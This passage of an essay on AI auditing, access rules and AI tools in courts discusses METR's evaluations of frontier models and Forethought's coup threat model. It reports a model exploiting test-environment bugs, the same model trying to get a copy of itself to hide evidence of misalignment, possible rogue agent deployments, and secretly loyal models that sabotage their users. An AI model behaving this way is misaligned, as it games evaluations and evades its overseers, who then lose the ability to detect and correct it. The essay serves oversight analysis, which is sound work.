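| Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The unredacted report and other materials | Redactions in its own public report |
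| Anthropic's report on automated AI research, May 2026 | A draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Whether to publish the internal evidence behind its report |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw chains of thought | Whether METR could publish conclusions that depended on private information |

The "railfree" version of Sol apparently lacked the usual safeguards, which matters because a refusal can hide what a model can do. METR used both versions through an online interface, and its list of what OpenAI provided includes neither the weights nor the ability to fine-tune. METR's summary also omits how many days its staff had and how much computing power they could use. Without those details, it is hard to tell how thorough a search was when it finds no serious problem.

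An audit can fail even when the auditor has the right model, as happened when METR tried to measure Sol's abilities. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. Counting these attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

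METR's own test was inconclusive, but METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores may well have been accurate, but they came from the company METR was examining.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says their review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

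The four-company exercise gave METR more independence. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but could not veto it. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not to make it highly robust. The finding was uncomfortable for the companies, which had cooperated voluntarily, and its publication is some evidence that METR could report bad news.

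The companies still influenced the report indirectly. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and quit after seeing its results. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a specific note. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says its need for good working relationships affected such decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

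Some auditors instead review a company's own report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the auditors could read what Anthropic had removed from the public version and assess whether the argument held up. Anthropic's report on automated research relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark where such evidence affected its conclusions, so readers can see which conclusions depend on evidence they can't verify.

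METR reviewed more than one version of each report and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. It promised to update its review if changes in the published sabotage report affected METR's opinion. This protects against a company getting approval for one document and publishing another, but only if METR is free to publish the update.

Most of this access covered models that companies use internally, often before release. Such use carries risk because an AI agent inside a company may be able to reach its code and computers, and a test just before the public launch comes too late to prevent that harm. The four-company exercise therefore examined companies rather than individual products, and METR designed it to be repeated whether or not anyone was releasing a model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise covering August to October 2026.

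Auditors sometimes have the deepest technical access to models whose developers give them no help. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without the Chinese developers' involvement. Anyone can download those models' weights and examine or fine-tune them. But auditors can't learn from the weights how a company monitors its own agents or what went wrong during training. OpenAI gave METR such information, including accounts of internal incidents, but not the weights of its model Sol.

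Counting outside tests is a poor way to compare developers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". That engagement included the Sol evaluation, in which OpenAI gave METR useful access but kept the right to block some conclusions. A better comparison would record the type of access and who controlled publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "AI Assurance Levels" to show what a reader must assume to trust an audit's conclusions.

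### Auditing with the developer's own tools

Permission to test a model doesn't necessarily include permission to use it as an assistant. An auditor might want the developer's best model to read thousands of chains of thought, write test software or look for contradictions in internal documents. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it says that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies have given it access and tokens (the units in which companies measure model use), which it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering". Companies therefore already supply some of the tools for checking their work, but an auditor may not be able to use their strongest internal models for any purpose it chooses.

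Refusing such help could leave the auditor far behind the company. A company can use its newest agents to work on its safety case, while an auditor with an older public model has a few weeks to check it. If the chains of thought run to millions of words, people can read only a sample, and an auditor without good AI may miss a rare but serious incident.

Accepting the help creates a different problem, because a model may overlook faults in itself or in a closely related model, much as a prosecutor and defender who use the same program may both miss the same video clip. The problem could be worse when the model is itself under investigation. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intended. METR doesn't report that the other copy complied, but the incidents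 are a good reason not to make Sol the only reviewer of its own records.

An auditor can partly measure how many problems a model misses by planting some in the records, as a defender's office could with old case files. If the model finds 40 of 50 planted problems, it probably misses about a fifth of similar problems. If it also finds 80 real problems, the records probably contain about 100. That estimate would be too low if real problems were harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely if a model has tried to hide them.

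Using another company's model would reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but could send one developer's secrets to its competitor. An auditor could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, which would keep the documents and the auditor's questions private, though the model might be less capable than the one under review. A sensible auditor might use the developer's best model for a first search, then check a sample of the results with an open-weight model and human readers. This takes more time than using one model, so the auditor would need access for longer.

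Free tokens also give developers some influence over an auditor's other work. A company that stopped providing them could make it slower or more expensive for METR to examine a rival. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and is funded by donations, which reduces the pressure. An auditor that depended on one developer for both fees and tools would be in a much weaker position.

### What the rules require

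European rules address the auditor's access most directly. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, asks signatories to test models that could pose systemic risks and to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them too. The evaluators should have adequate access, time and computing power. The two main exceptions are for companies whose model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, and for companies that searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

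Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so in 2025. Companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign, and the code is one way to show that they do. The Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts, and request access to the model through an interface or to its source code, which private auditors have no power to do. The word "adequate" is open to interpretation, and a company may be the first to judge whether its new model is similar enough to an old one to qualify for the exception.

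The United States relies on voluntary promises. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company agreed to four layers of control: the controls themselves, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

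Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies must also have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors may therefore start checking the controls before the companies have settled the standards for them.

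Under the accord text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor must assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is narrower than asking whether a model is safe. If a company intends its monitor to check 1% of its agents' actions, an auditor could confirm that it does so even if 1% is far too little. The accord doesn't stop the auditor from objecting, but the company could satisfy it without asking whether 1% is enough.

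The accord also doesn't define auditor independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, because the accord doesn't say who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, an auditor might have helped design the controls or agreed to leave a major risk out of the review. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from rules requiring accredited auditors, but these are familiar problems in financial auditing and the concern is reasonable.

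Under a June 2026 executive order, the US government can get up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). A draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes this access as a request. Because the period is tied to release, it doesn't directly cover a model that a company uses internally for months.

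Government access doesn't automatically inform the public. In a coalition letter in September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the administration to release its framework for reviewing the most advanced models. ARI argued that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules, and that a government that checks AI developers should itself be open to public oversight. The government should keep some details of a dangerous ability secret, but it could publish what kinds of tests it runs and what access it receives without publishing every result.

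### Security, secrecy and cost

Developers have a serious reason to protect their models' weights. OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly and encrypting its saved copies. A leak of Astra's weights could harm people unconnected to the company, whereas a leak of TrueAllele's code would mainly hurt its owner.

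An auditor can use many white-box methods without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which the auditor sends analysis programs to run on the company's computers. The auditor could first develop these programs on a mock version of the model. This protects the weights better than sending them to the auditor, but some combinations of internal numbers would still let someone reconstruct the weights. A company may therefore have good grounds to refuse a particular request, but it could also use this risk as an excuse to refuse a harmless one. Casper and colleagues propose that someone should adjudicate such disputes.

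Auditors could work more freely in a secure room on the company's premises, where they would have full access to the model but could not take it away. On-site inspection has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit facilities. Those inspectors work under international agreements, while an AI auditor may have only a contract with the company. Supervised access also lets the company watch what the auditor investigates, so the contract would need to protect the auditor's notes and limit who could see them.

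Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights because people can remember them. METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers who need it and refers to the models by code names (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. This is plausible for a single company's secrets, but an auditor who works for several developers could learn something about all of them. Financial auditors handle the same problem with confidentiality clauses, training and professional rules. These measures are a better answer to the risk than refusing access altogether.

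Small developers have a stronger case for objecting to the cost of audits than the companies that signed the accord. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that audits cost more as the level of assurance rises. Staff at the four companies put substantial effort into METR's exercise, which had no established template. A small firm may not be able to spare engineers for months, and Desai warns that expensive audits could shut small firms out. Matching the depth of access to the risk would avoid some of this expense. A developer with a modest model could let auditors query it and read a few documents, while one whose model can break into well-protected systems should expect auditors to ask to fine-tune the model, see internal records and use a room on its premises.

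## The case for equal access and the measures tried so far

The strongest argument for access parity is that a government or AI developer could have AI so powerful that no court, legislature or auditor could keep up with what that government or developer does. This would be a worse failure than an auditor with poor access missing a fault in one company's model, as might happen now. The argument doesn't depend on showing that unequal AI has already changed any verdicts.

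### If one side alone has the strongest AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers an extreme case in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. It starts from the premise that even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. If AI could do their jobs, a leader could replace them with systems that obey one person.

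The argument also assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. In April 2025, Forethought described such abilities as far beyond the AI of the time. Models have since come much closer in cyber offence, as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra indicates.

Forethought then argues that very few people may control AI this strong. Rising costs could leave fewer companies able to compete, and a company whose AI does its research could pull far ahead. A government might also merge the leading projects into one. Inside a company, employees could lose access as models become more dangerous or as AI takes over their work, while the chief executive could still demand access. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months would be a much bigger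 advantage if progress sped up.

If many groups had the same AI capabilities, they could keep each other in check. If only one group had them, it could hide how capable its models were, or give a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve one person while appearing to serve everybody. Auditors might miss a secret loyalty because their own AI was weaker than the developer's, or because they couldn't see enough of the model and its training data.

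Forethought focuses mainly on coups, but it also expects leaders to use AI to look for legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Courts could then lose power without anyone openly defying them. If an agency uses AI to issue ten times as many orders as before, each with a hundred pages of reasons, and a court can still review only the same number, the share it reviews falls to a tenth of what it was, unless it relies on the agency's own summaries.

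The size of the gap matters a great deal. In the contest model, a party wins a quarter of the time if its opponent's dollars are three times as effective as its own, but only about 1% of the time if they are a hundred times as effective.

Forethought wants safeguards in place before AI can help much with a coup, because people who took power this way might keep it indefinitely, and it would then be too late to correct the mistake. Even powerful people have a reason to agree to safeguards now, since they don't know who will be in a position to seize power later. The risk of a permanent mistake is a good reason to act early against a coup, but a much weaker reason to buy a county's public defenders the same software as its prosecutors, because the county can reverse a bad choice.

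### Which abilities to share, and with whom

Forethought doesn't recommend giving every ability to everyone. It proposes different rules according to how much harm each could do.

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | First, people who secure critical systems, under close monitoring |
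| AI research | The developer's employees and its auditors |
| Planning strategy | Usually the public, or otherwise a range of groups that includes auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

When an ability is too dangerous to release, Forethought would still share it with outsiders such as auditors, government AI safety institutes, and representatives of the executive and the legislature. It doesn't list judges or defence lawyers. Both groups would benefit if strategic planning tools were public, but a judge has little use for a model that can break into networks. In a court case about such a model, it would make more sense to give an independent expert access to it and let both parties question the expert.

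In addition to sharing, Forethought wants developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers. It favours writing safeguards into contracts between governments and AI companies, partly because a government can't change a company's terms on its own.

### Objections to wider access

Abilities that help a court or auditor match a powerful opponent could also help criminals. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that competitors and eventually open models will match the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos, so a coup will need fewer people. A small group could take power by disrupting important computer systems at the right moment, without having to overpower the state. Wider access could therefore make it harder for one group to dominate but also let more groups try.

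Forethought accepts this trade-off and prefers to give dangerous abilities to several monitored groups. Withholding them from everyone is safe only if nobody can get around the restrictions, because anyone who did would be the only one with those abilities. The objection matters little for most court work, since searching police video or finding a precedent is not dangerous. But a general-purpose model that can search video may also be able to attack a network. Developers then have to block the attack without refusing legitimate requests, such as a defense lawyer's questions about malware in a hacking case.

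Giving both sides the same AI also leaves their other powers unequal. A court with AI as good as the president's might recognise an unlawful order within minutes, but it would still need officials to obey its ruling. If the president had replaced those officials with AI loyal to one person, a faster ruling would achieve little. On Forethought's own account of power, whom the AI obeys may matter more than who else has a copy. Ordinary criminal cases have a milder version of this problem. Police can search a suspect's home and question witnesses. A defender with the same software as the prosecutor can't search homes and may lack an investigator to question witnesses.

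Both sides may also spend more without either gaining, as the contest model predicts when opponents buy the same tool. How much this waste matters depends on the dispute. The public gains something if equal tools preserve a court's ability to stop an unlawful detention, but much less if two companies spend twice as much arguing over a contract and have the same chances of winning as before.

Finally, institutions may come to depend on the companies they are supposed to check. A company could raise its price or withdraw a product in the middle of a case. Forethought describes a worse case, in which a secretly loyal model helps its master fully but deliberately does poor work for everyone else or gives the master's opponents misleading advice. An auditor or legislature using that model would have only nominally equal access. Using models from several developers would make such sabotage harder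 to hide, though it would cost more and wouldn't help if all the models had the same fault.

Relying on AI can be a problem even when the software is honest. *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, an essay on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's website, warns that lawyers and judges who use AI to organise evidence may let it determine what counts as relevant. The essay still argues for giving defenders more AI, with people checking the results.

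### Paying for the weaker side's tools

These objections suggest that a measure's design matters as much as its aim of equality. Most of the evidence on the measures tried so far is about how well a tool works, with hardly any on the outcomes of cases.

| Measure | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for the weaker side's tools | Lancaster County, Nebraska; Los Angeles County | A target for less typing in Los Angeles |
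| Shared tools | New Jersey's public defender | Lawyers' ratings of search results |
| Tools run by courts | Los Angeles; planned for England and Wales | A trial of debt case reviews with law students |
| Limits on the stronger side | Police report laws in Utah and California; page limits | An experiment on persuasion, outside court |
| Access for official checkers | European Union; New York's new enforcement unit | Reports of faults found, but no comparison of outcomes |

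Lancaster County, Nebraska, approved AI tools for both its prosecutors and its public defenders in September 2026, as Adcox reports in *Lancaster County Approves AI Technology for Prosecutors and Public Defenders* (2026). This is about as direct an attempt at equal access as a county can make. A board that pays for both sides can see whether one is falling behind, which is harder when each office applies for its own grants.

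The decision is too recent to have shown results. The county could first give the tools to a randomly chosen half of the lawyers in each office, then compare how much of the evidence the two groups of defenders open and how long their clients wait in jail for a decision. If it gives everyone the tools at once, it will be much harder to separate the tools' effect from that of a change in crime or staffing.

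Los Angeles County's public defender has spent money on software that extracts details from scanned court papers and puts them into case records. AWS, which worked with the office on the software, says a person checks the extracted information before it goes into the case file. The check matters because a wrong hearing date could cause a client to miss court.

The 85% cut in data entry was a target that NACDL says the project was "designed to" achieve. But *Success Stories From Public Defenders Using Technology*, a blog post from Reduct.Video, which sells video software to defenders, reports it as a result. The post also dates the project to 2019, while Clark's white paper puts its start in 2023.

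An 85% cut in typing would save less than 85% of the work if staff had to check what the software extracted. If a batch of papers took 100 hours to type in, the cut would leave 15 hours of typing. If checking took another 25, the office would save 60 hours. Those hours would help clients only if the office used them for something useful, such as getting files to lawyers sooner.

Public funding is most likely to fail if it pays only for licences. In the legal aid trial, people who also got training and support were more likely to report benefits than those who got only the tools. A county might also treat the purchase as a reason not to hire more lawyers, which would leave defenders with better software but even less time with each client.

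### New Jersey's shared search engine

Offices can also build tools together or share what they have built. The best-documented example is the search engine that Princeton researchers built with New Jersey's public defender. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the office chose it after trying a more ambitious idea.

The office first tested NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions using documents the user supplies. Experienced defenders asked it 100 questions and found problems in 66% of the answers. Some answers contained invented citations or misdescribed their sources, and others missed a legal distinction or were incomplete. The office had good reason not to rely on NotebookLM, though newer models would probably do better.

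The office also considered a search of all state and federal judgments, but worried that it would return rulings a higher court had since overturned, so it decided to search its own work instead. The collection contains 2,896 appeal briefs from the past 25 years, 168 internal documents, and 351 public directives. The internal documents and directives include warnings about overturned cases. Software divides the collection into about 140,000 passages, and a lawyer who enters a question gets up to five of them. A language model adds a short summary of each case to help the lawyer choose which brief to open. The summary could be wrong, but the lawyer can check it against the brief.

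In three rounds of testing, experienced defenders submitted 194 queries and rated most of the passages they got back. They judged 66% of the rated passages relevant. The 66% of NotebookLM answers with problems measures something different, and the match is a coincidence. An irrelevant passage wastes a little time, which is less serious than an invented citation ending up in a court filing.

The software can return mostly relevant results and still miss many relevant passages. To study this, the researchers built a public test collection from public briefs and directives. On average, the best of eight ready-made search models found only 37% of the known relevant passages in its first five results. A defender who finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the office has never written about the issue.

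Some of the misses affected the defence in particular. Prosecutors often use Rule 404(b) to introduce a defendant's past acts. In "reverse 404(b)", the defence introduces someone else's past acts to suggest that that person committed the crime. When a defender searched for reverse 404(b), the software returned only results about ordinary 404(b). A general legal tool could make the same mistake for both sides but harm the defence more.

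Training on standard legal data didn't solve the problem, and models trained on bar exam questions became worse at finding what defenders wanted. The researchers got better results by training on artificial questions modelled on defenders' real ones, and by having another model expand each query with a short legal analysis. These changes raised one small model's score on the public collection from 27% to 36%, almost as high as the best large model's. An office that can't afford much computing power could therefore still have a useful search engine.

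The researchers released the public collection, their trained models and their code, which other defender offices could use to build something similar. They could not release New Jersey's confidential files, so each office needs to use its own files. Private lawyers have too few briefs of their own, so a state could let them search the public defender's collection, with safeguards for clients' information.

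Nobody has published a comparison of New Jersey cases with and without the search engine. Stammbach and Henderson report that Jennifer Sellitti, the state's public defender, has said lawyers now have more time to sit with clients. Her claim is plausible, but the published tests measured whether passages were relevant, not how many hours lawyers saved or what happened to their clients.

A tool for reviewing evidence could help more defenders than one for legal research. *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data* proposes a non-profit system that would run on defenders' own computers and mark searches, arrests and rights warnings in police video. It would also transcribe African American Vernacular English more accurately. The essay gives the example of Warren Demesme, who told police, "just give me a lawyer dog". A judge treated "lawyer dog" as too ambiguous to count as a request for a lawyer,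 though "dog" was probably a form of address. A good transcript might have made that clearer, but the judge would still have had to accept that reading.

The essay describes a design, not a working product, and argues that a non-profit could serve offices that can't afford commercial tools such as JusticeText. Someone would have to pay for computers and repairs after the first grant ended. Shared tools often fail at this stage because many offices want to use them but none is responsible for maintaining them.

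### Insurance for people who rely on AI advice

A lawyer can check a bad search result, but a person without a lawyer may not notice bad advice until it has lost them the case. In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) propose that companies offering AI legal advice carry insurance against such errors. They argue that requiring a human lawyer to check every answer would make the service too expensive for many people who need it.

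Suing the company afterwards is rarely practical. The company may have disclaimed responsibility in its terms of service, and the customer would have to prove that the advice caused the loss, which requires the legal help they couldn't afford in the first place. A small company can also advise thousands of people, and if its software makes the same mistake for many of them, it may have too little money to compensate them.

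For example, suppose a service has 10,000 customers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of losing $20,000 because of bad advice. About ten customers will lose a total of $200,000. If the company has only $50,000, it can cover just a quarter of their losses. Insurance that paid all ten would cost $20 per customer plus the insurer's expenses. If the company halved its error rate, the $20 would fall to $10. Amir and colleagues want premiums to depend on performance in this way so that companies have a financial reason to improve.

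The proposal also addresses people who don't know the risk they are taking. Amir and colleagues give the example of Joe, who wants an airline to refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would charge $500, so Joe would give up, but an AI service that charges $10 could make the claim worthwhile. If Joe has an 80% chance of success, suing is worth $40 minus the $10 fee, or $30. But if there is also a 1% chance that the AI invents a case and the judge orders Joe to pay $5,000, that risk costs $50 on average, and Joe should expect to lose $20 by suing.

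Amir and colleagues propose the scheme but do not report a test of it. Its main weakness is that AI errors may not be independent. An insurer can cope more easily with ten customers losing money every year than with one faulty update that causes 5,000 people to miss a deadline. The insurer would also have to work out whether bad advice or a weak claim caused a loss, since many self-represented people lose anyway. Insurers might refuse to cover court penalties. Money is a poor remedy for someone who followed bad advice and went to prison, so the idea suits small civil claims much better than criminal cases.

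### Tools run by the court

A court can try to reduce the gap by running AI itself, either giving both parties the same tool or using one to help the judge when a party lacks good representation. The debt review assistant in Los Angeles is a tool for judges, and its trial with law students remains the best evidence that a court's own AI can catch errors an absent defendant would have wanted to point out.

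In June 2026 the government announced a broader plan for England and Wales, including AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases. According to the UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, the assistants would help legal professionals with research and case analysis. A separate tool would help judges identify cases ready for trial and group similar hearings. The assistants were "yet to be developed" when announced, according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026), and the government promised to try them in controlled settings before any use in court.

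The announcement left open whether defence lawyers would get the same assistants as prosecutors. Scottish Legal News' *England* described them as tools for judges, with no role in judicial decisions. If only judges use them, neither side gains better tools for preparing its case. If prosecutors also get them but a small defence firm does not, a project meant to reduce delays would widen the gap between the two sides. If defence lawyers get them too, they would have to enter confidential plans into a system run by the government that is prosecuting their client. The court would need to keep each side's material separate and out of the government's reach.

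Court staff already do research that the parties never see, but one biased model could affect thousands of cases in the same way. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has asked for a thorough evaluation. That evaluation should test whether the summaries leave out evidence that helps the defence more often than evidence that helps the prosecution. Faster trials alone would be a poor measure of success, since a court could save time by overlooking things.

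It isn't clear how far the plan has got. In October a new Lord Chancellor, Alex Norris, responded to a major review of the criminal courts. The Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) announced £17.4 million for first hearings by video link from police stations, and up to £5 million for staff who keep cases moving. It didn't mention the AI assistants, though the government may not have dropped them.

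The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, has also warned against a different inequality, a two-tier system in which the City of London's law firms use the latest AI while courts remain "stuck in the analogue age", as Rose reports in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (2026). Better tools could help judges cope with more and longer filings from both sides, but they would not help a party who can't produce a good filing.

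Two of California's largest courts are already testing a tool that drafts orders and writes research memos, mainly in civil cases, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. Documents obtained by the news organisation CalMatters suggest that courts could extend its use to criminal cases. The parties can't tell whether a judge has used the tool on their case, so they have less reason to check the order for the errors such software tends to make. Courts could solve much of this problem by disclosing when they use the tool, without releasing judges' private drafts.

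### Limits on the stronger side

Another approach is to restrict the better-equipped party or make it disclose more. Disclosure rules such as California's, which requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report, cost the defence no money and work even when its lawyer has no AI. But a defender with too many cases may not have time to compare the draft with the video.

The Home Office's *Government response to Part One of the Independent Review of Disclosure* (2026) sets out plans for England and Wales to use more AI in disclosure, the process by which prosecutors decide which material the defence should receive. Technology would help to identify, review and list material under human supervision, according to the law firm Stone King's *Modernising disclosure in criminal cases*. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges would contribute to a protocol on the ethical use of AI.

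Involving defence lawyers is a good idea because they are more likely than prosecutors to think of searching for an alibi or a witness's earlier lie. A general protocol may not be enough, so it should let the defence propose search terms in a particular case and see how the software performed on a sample of the documents it rejected. Stone King also questions whether the plan will save time if people have to review everything the software produces. If they review only what it selects, they will save more time but may never find the evidence it missed.

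Page limits may also help. In one experiment, AI lost its advantage over elite debaters when it had to write at human speed and length, though the experiment did not involve judges. A party can get around a limit on each document by filing more motions, unless the court limits those too.

The same cap can affect the two sides differently. A company's lawyers know which ten pages matter, while a self-represented person may leave out the best fact to make room for a weak legal argument. Many of the longest AI-written filings come from people without lawyers, so a cap may mostly restrict the weaker party. Courts could reduce the harm by letting people correct rejected filings and providing forms with spaces for the important facts.

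The protective orders that ruled out cheap tools showed that bans on AI have a similar problem. Bans are also hard to enforce against anyone who uses AI in private and rewrites the output.

### Access for official checkers

Guaranteed access for official bodies is the measure closest to Forethought's proposal. The European Commission can already request access to a developer's model or source code under the AI Act. In New York, the state attorney general has set up a unit to enforce state AI laws, investigate possible harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit gives the state more people who can ask good questions, but doesn't by itself guarantee them access to any company's newest model.

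A checker needs both the legal right to see a system and the means to examine it. The IRS can demand almost any partnership's records but audits fewer than one in a thousand large partnerships. An AI regulator with the right to inspect a model could be similarly limited if it lacked engineers and computing power.

Delay could also undermine such access. Forethought expects that advanced AI could do at least a month's thinking in a day. If so, a developer's models could do two and a half years of thinking while inspectors waited 30 days for permission. Inspectors would therefore need access to the models companies use internally, not just those about to go on sale.

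Forethought recommends that auditors looking for secret loyalties see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and a record of who changed it. A model with a hidden loyalty may pass every ordinary test, but training the loyalty into it could leave traces in those records. Governments could check whether this access is enough by having one team plant a hidden loyalty in a test model and several others look for it. If teams with full records succeed and those with only a chat window fail, lawmakers would know what access to require.

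Even an agency with good software may be unwilling to expose a president's misuse of AI if the president controls the agency. Forethought therefore wants developers to share information about their models with legislators from all major parties as well as executive officials. New York's attorney general is somewhat independent of the governor because voters elect the two separately. But a state office that relied on one company's model to investigate that company would still need a second model, or people with enough time, to check the first model's work.
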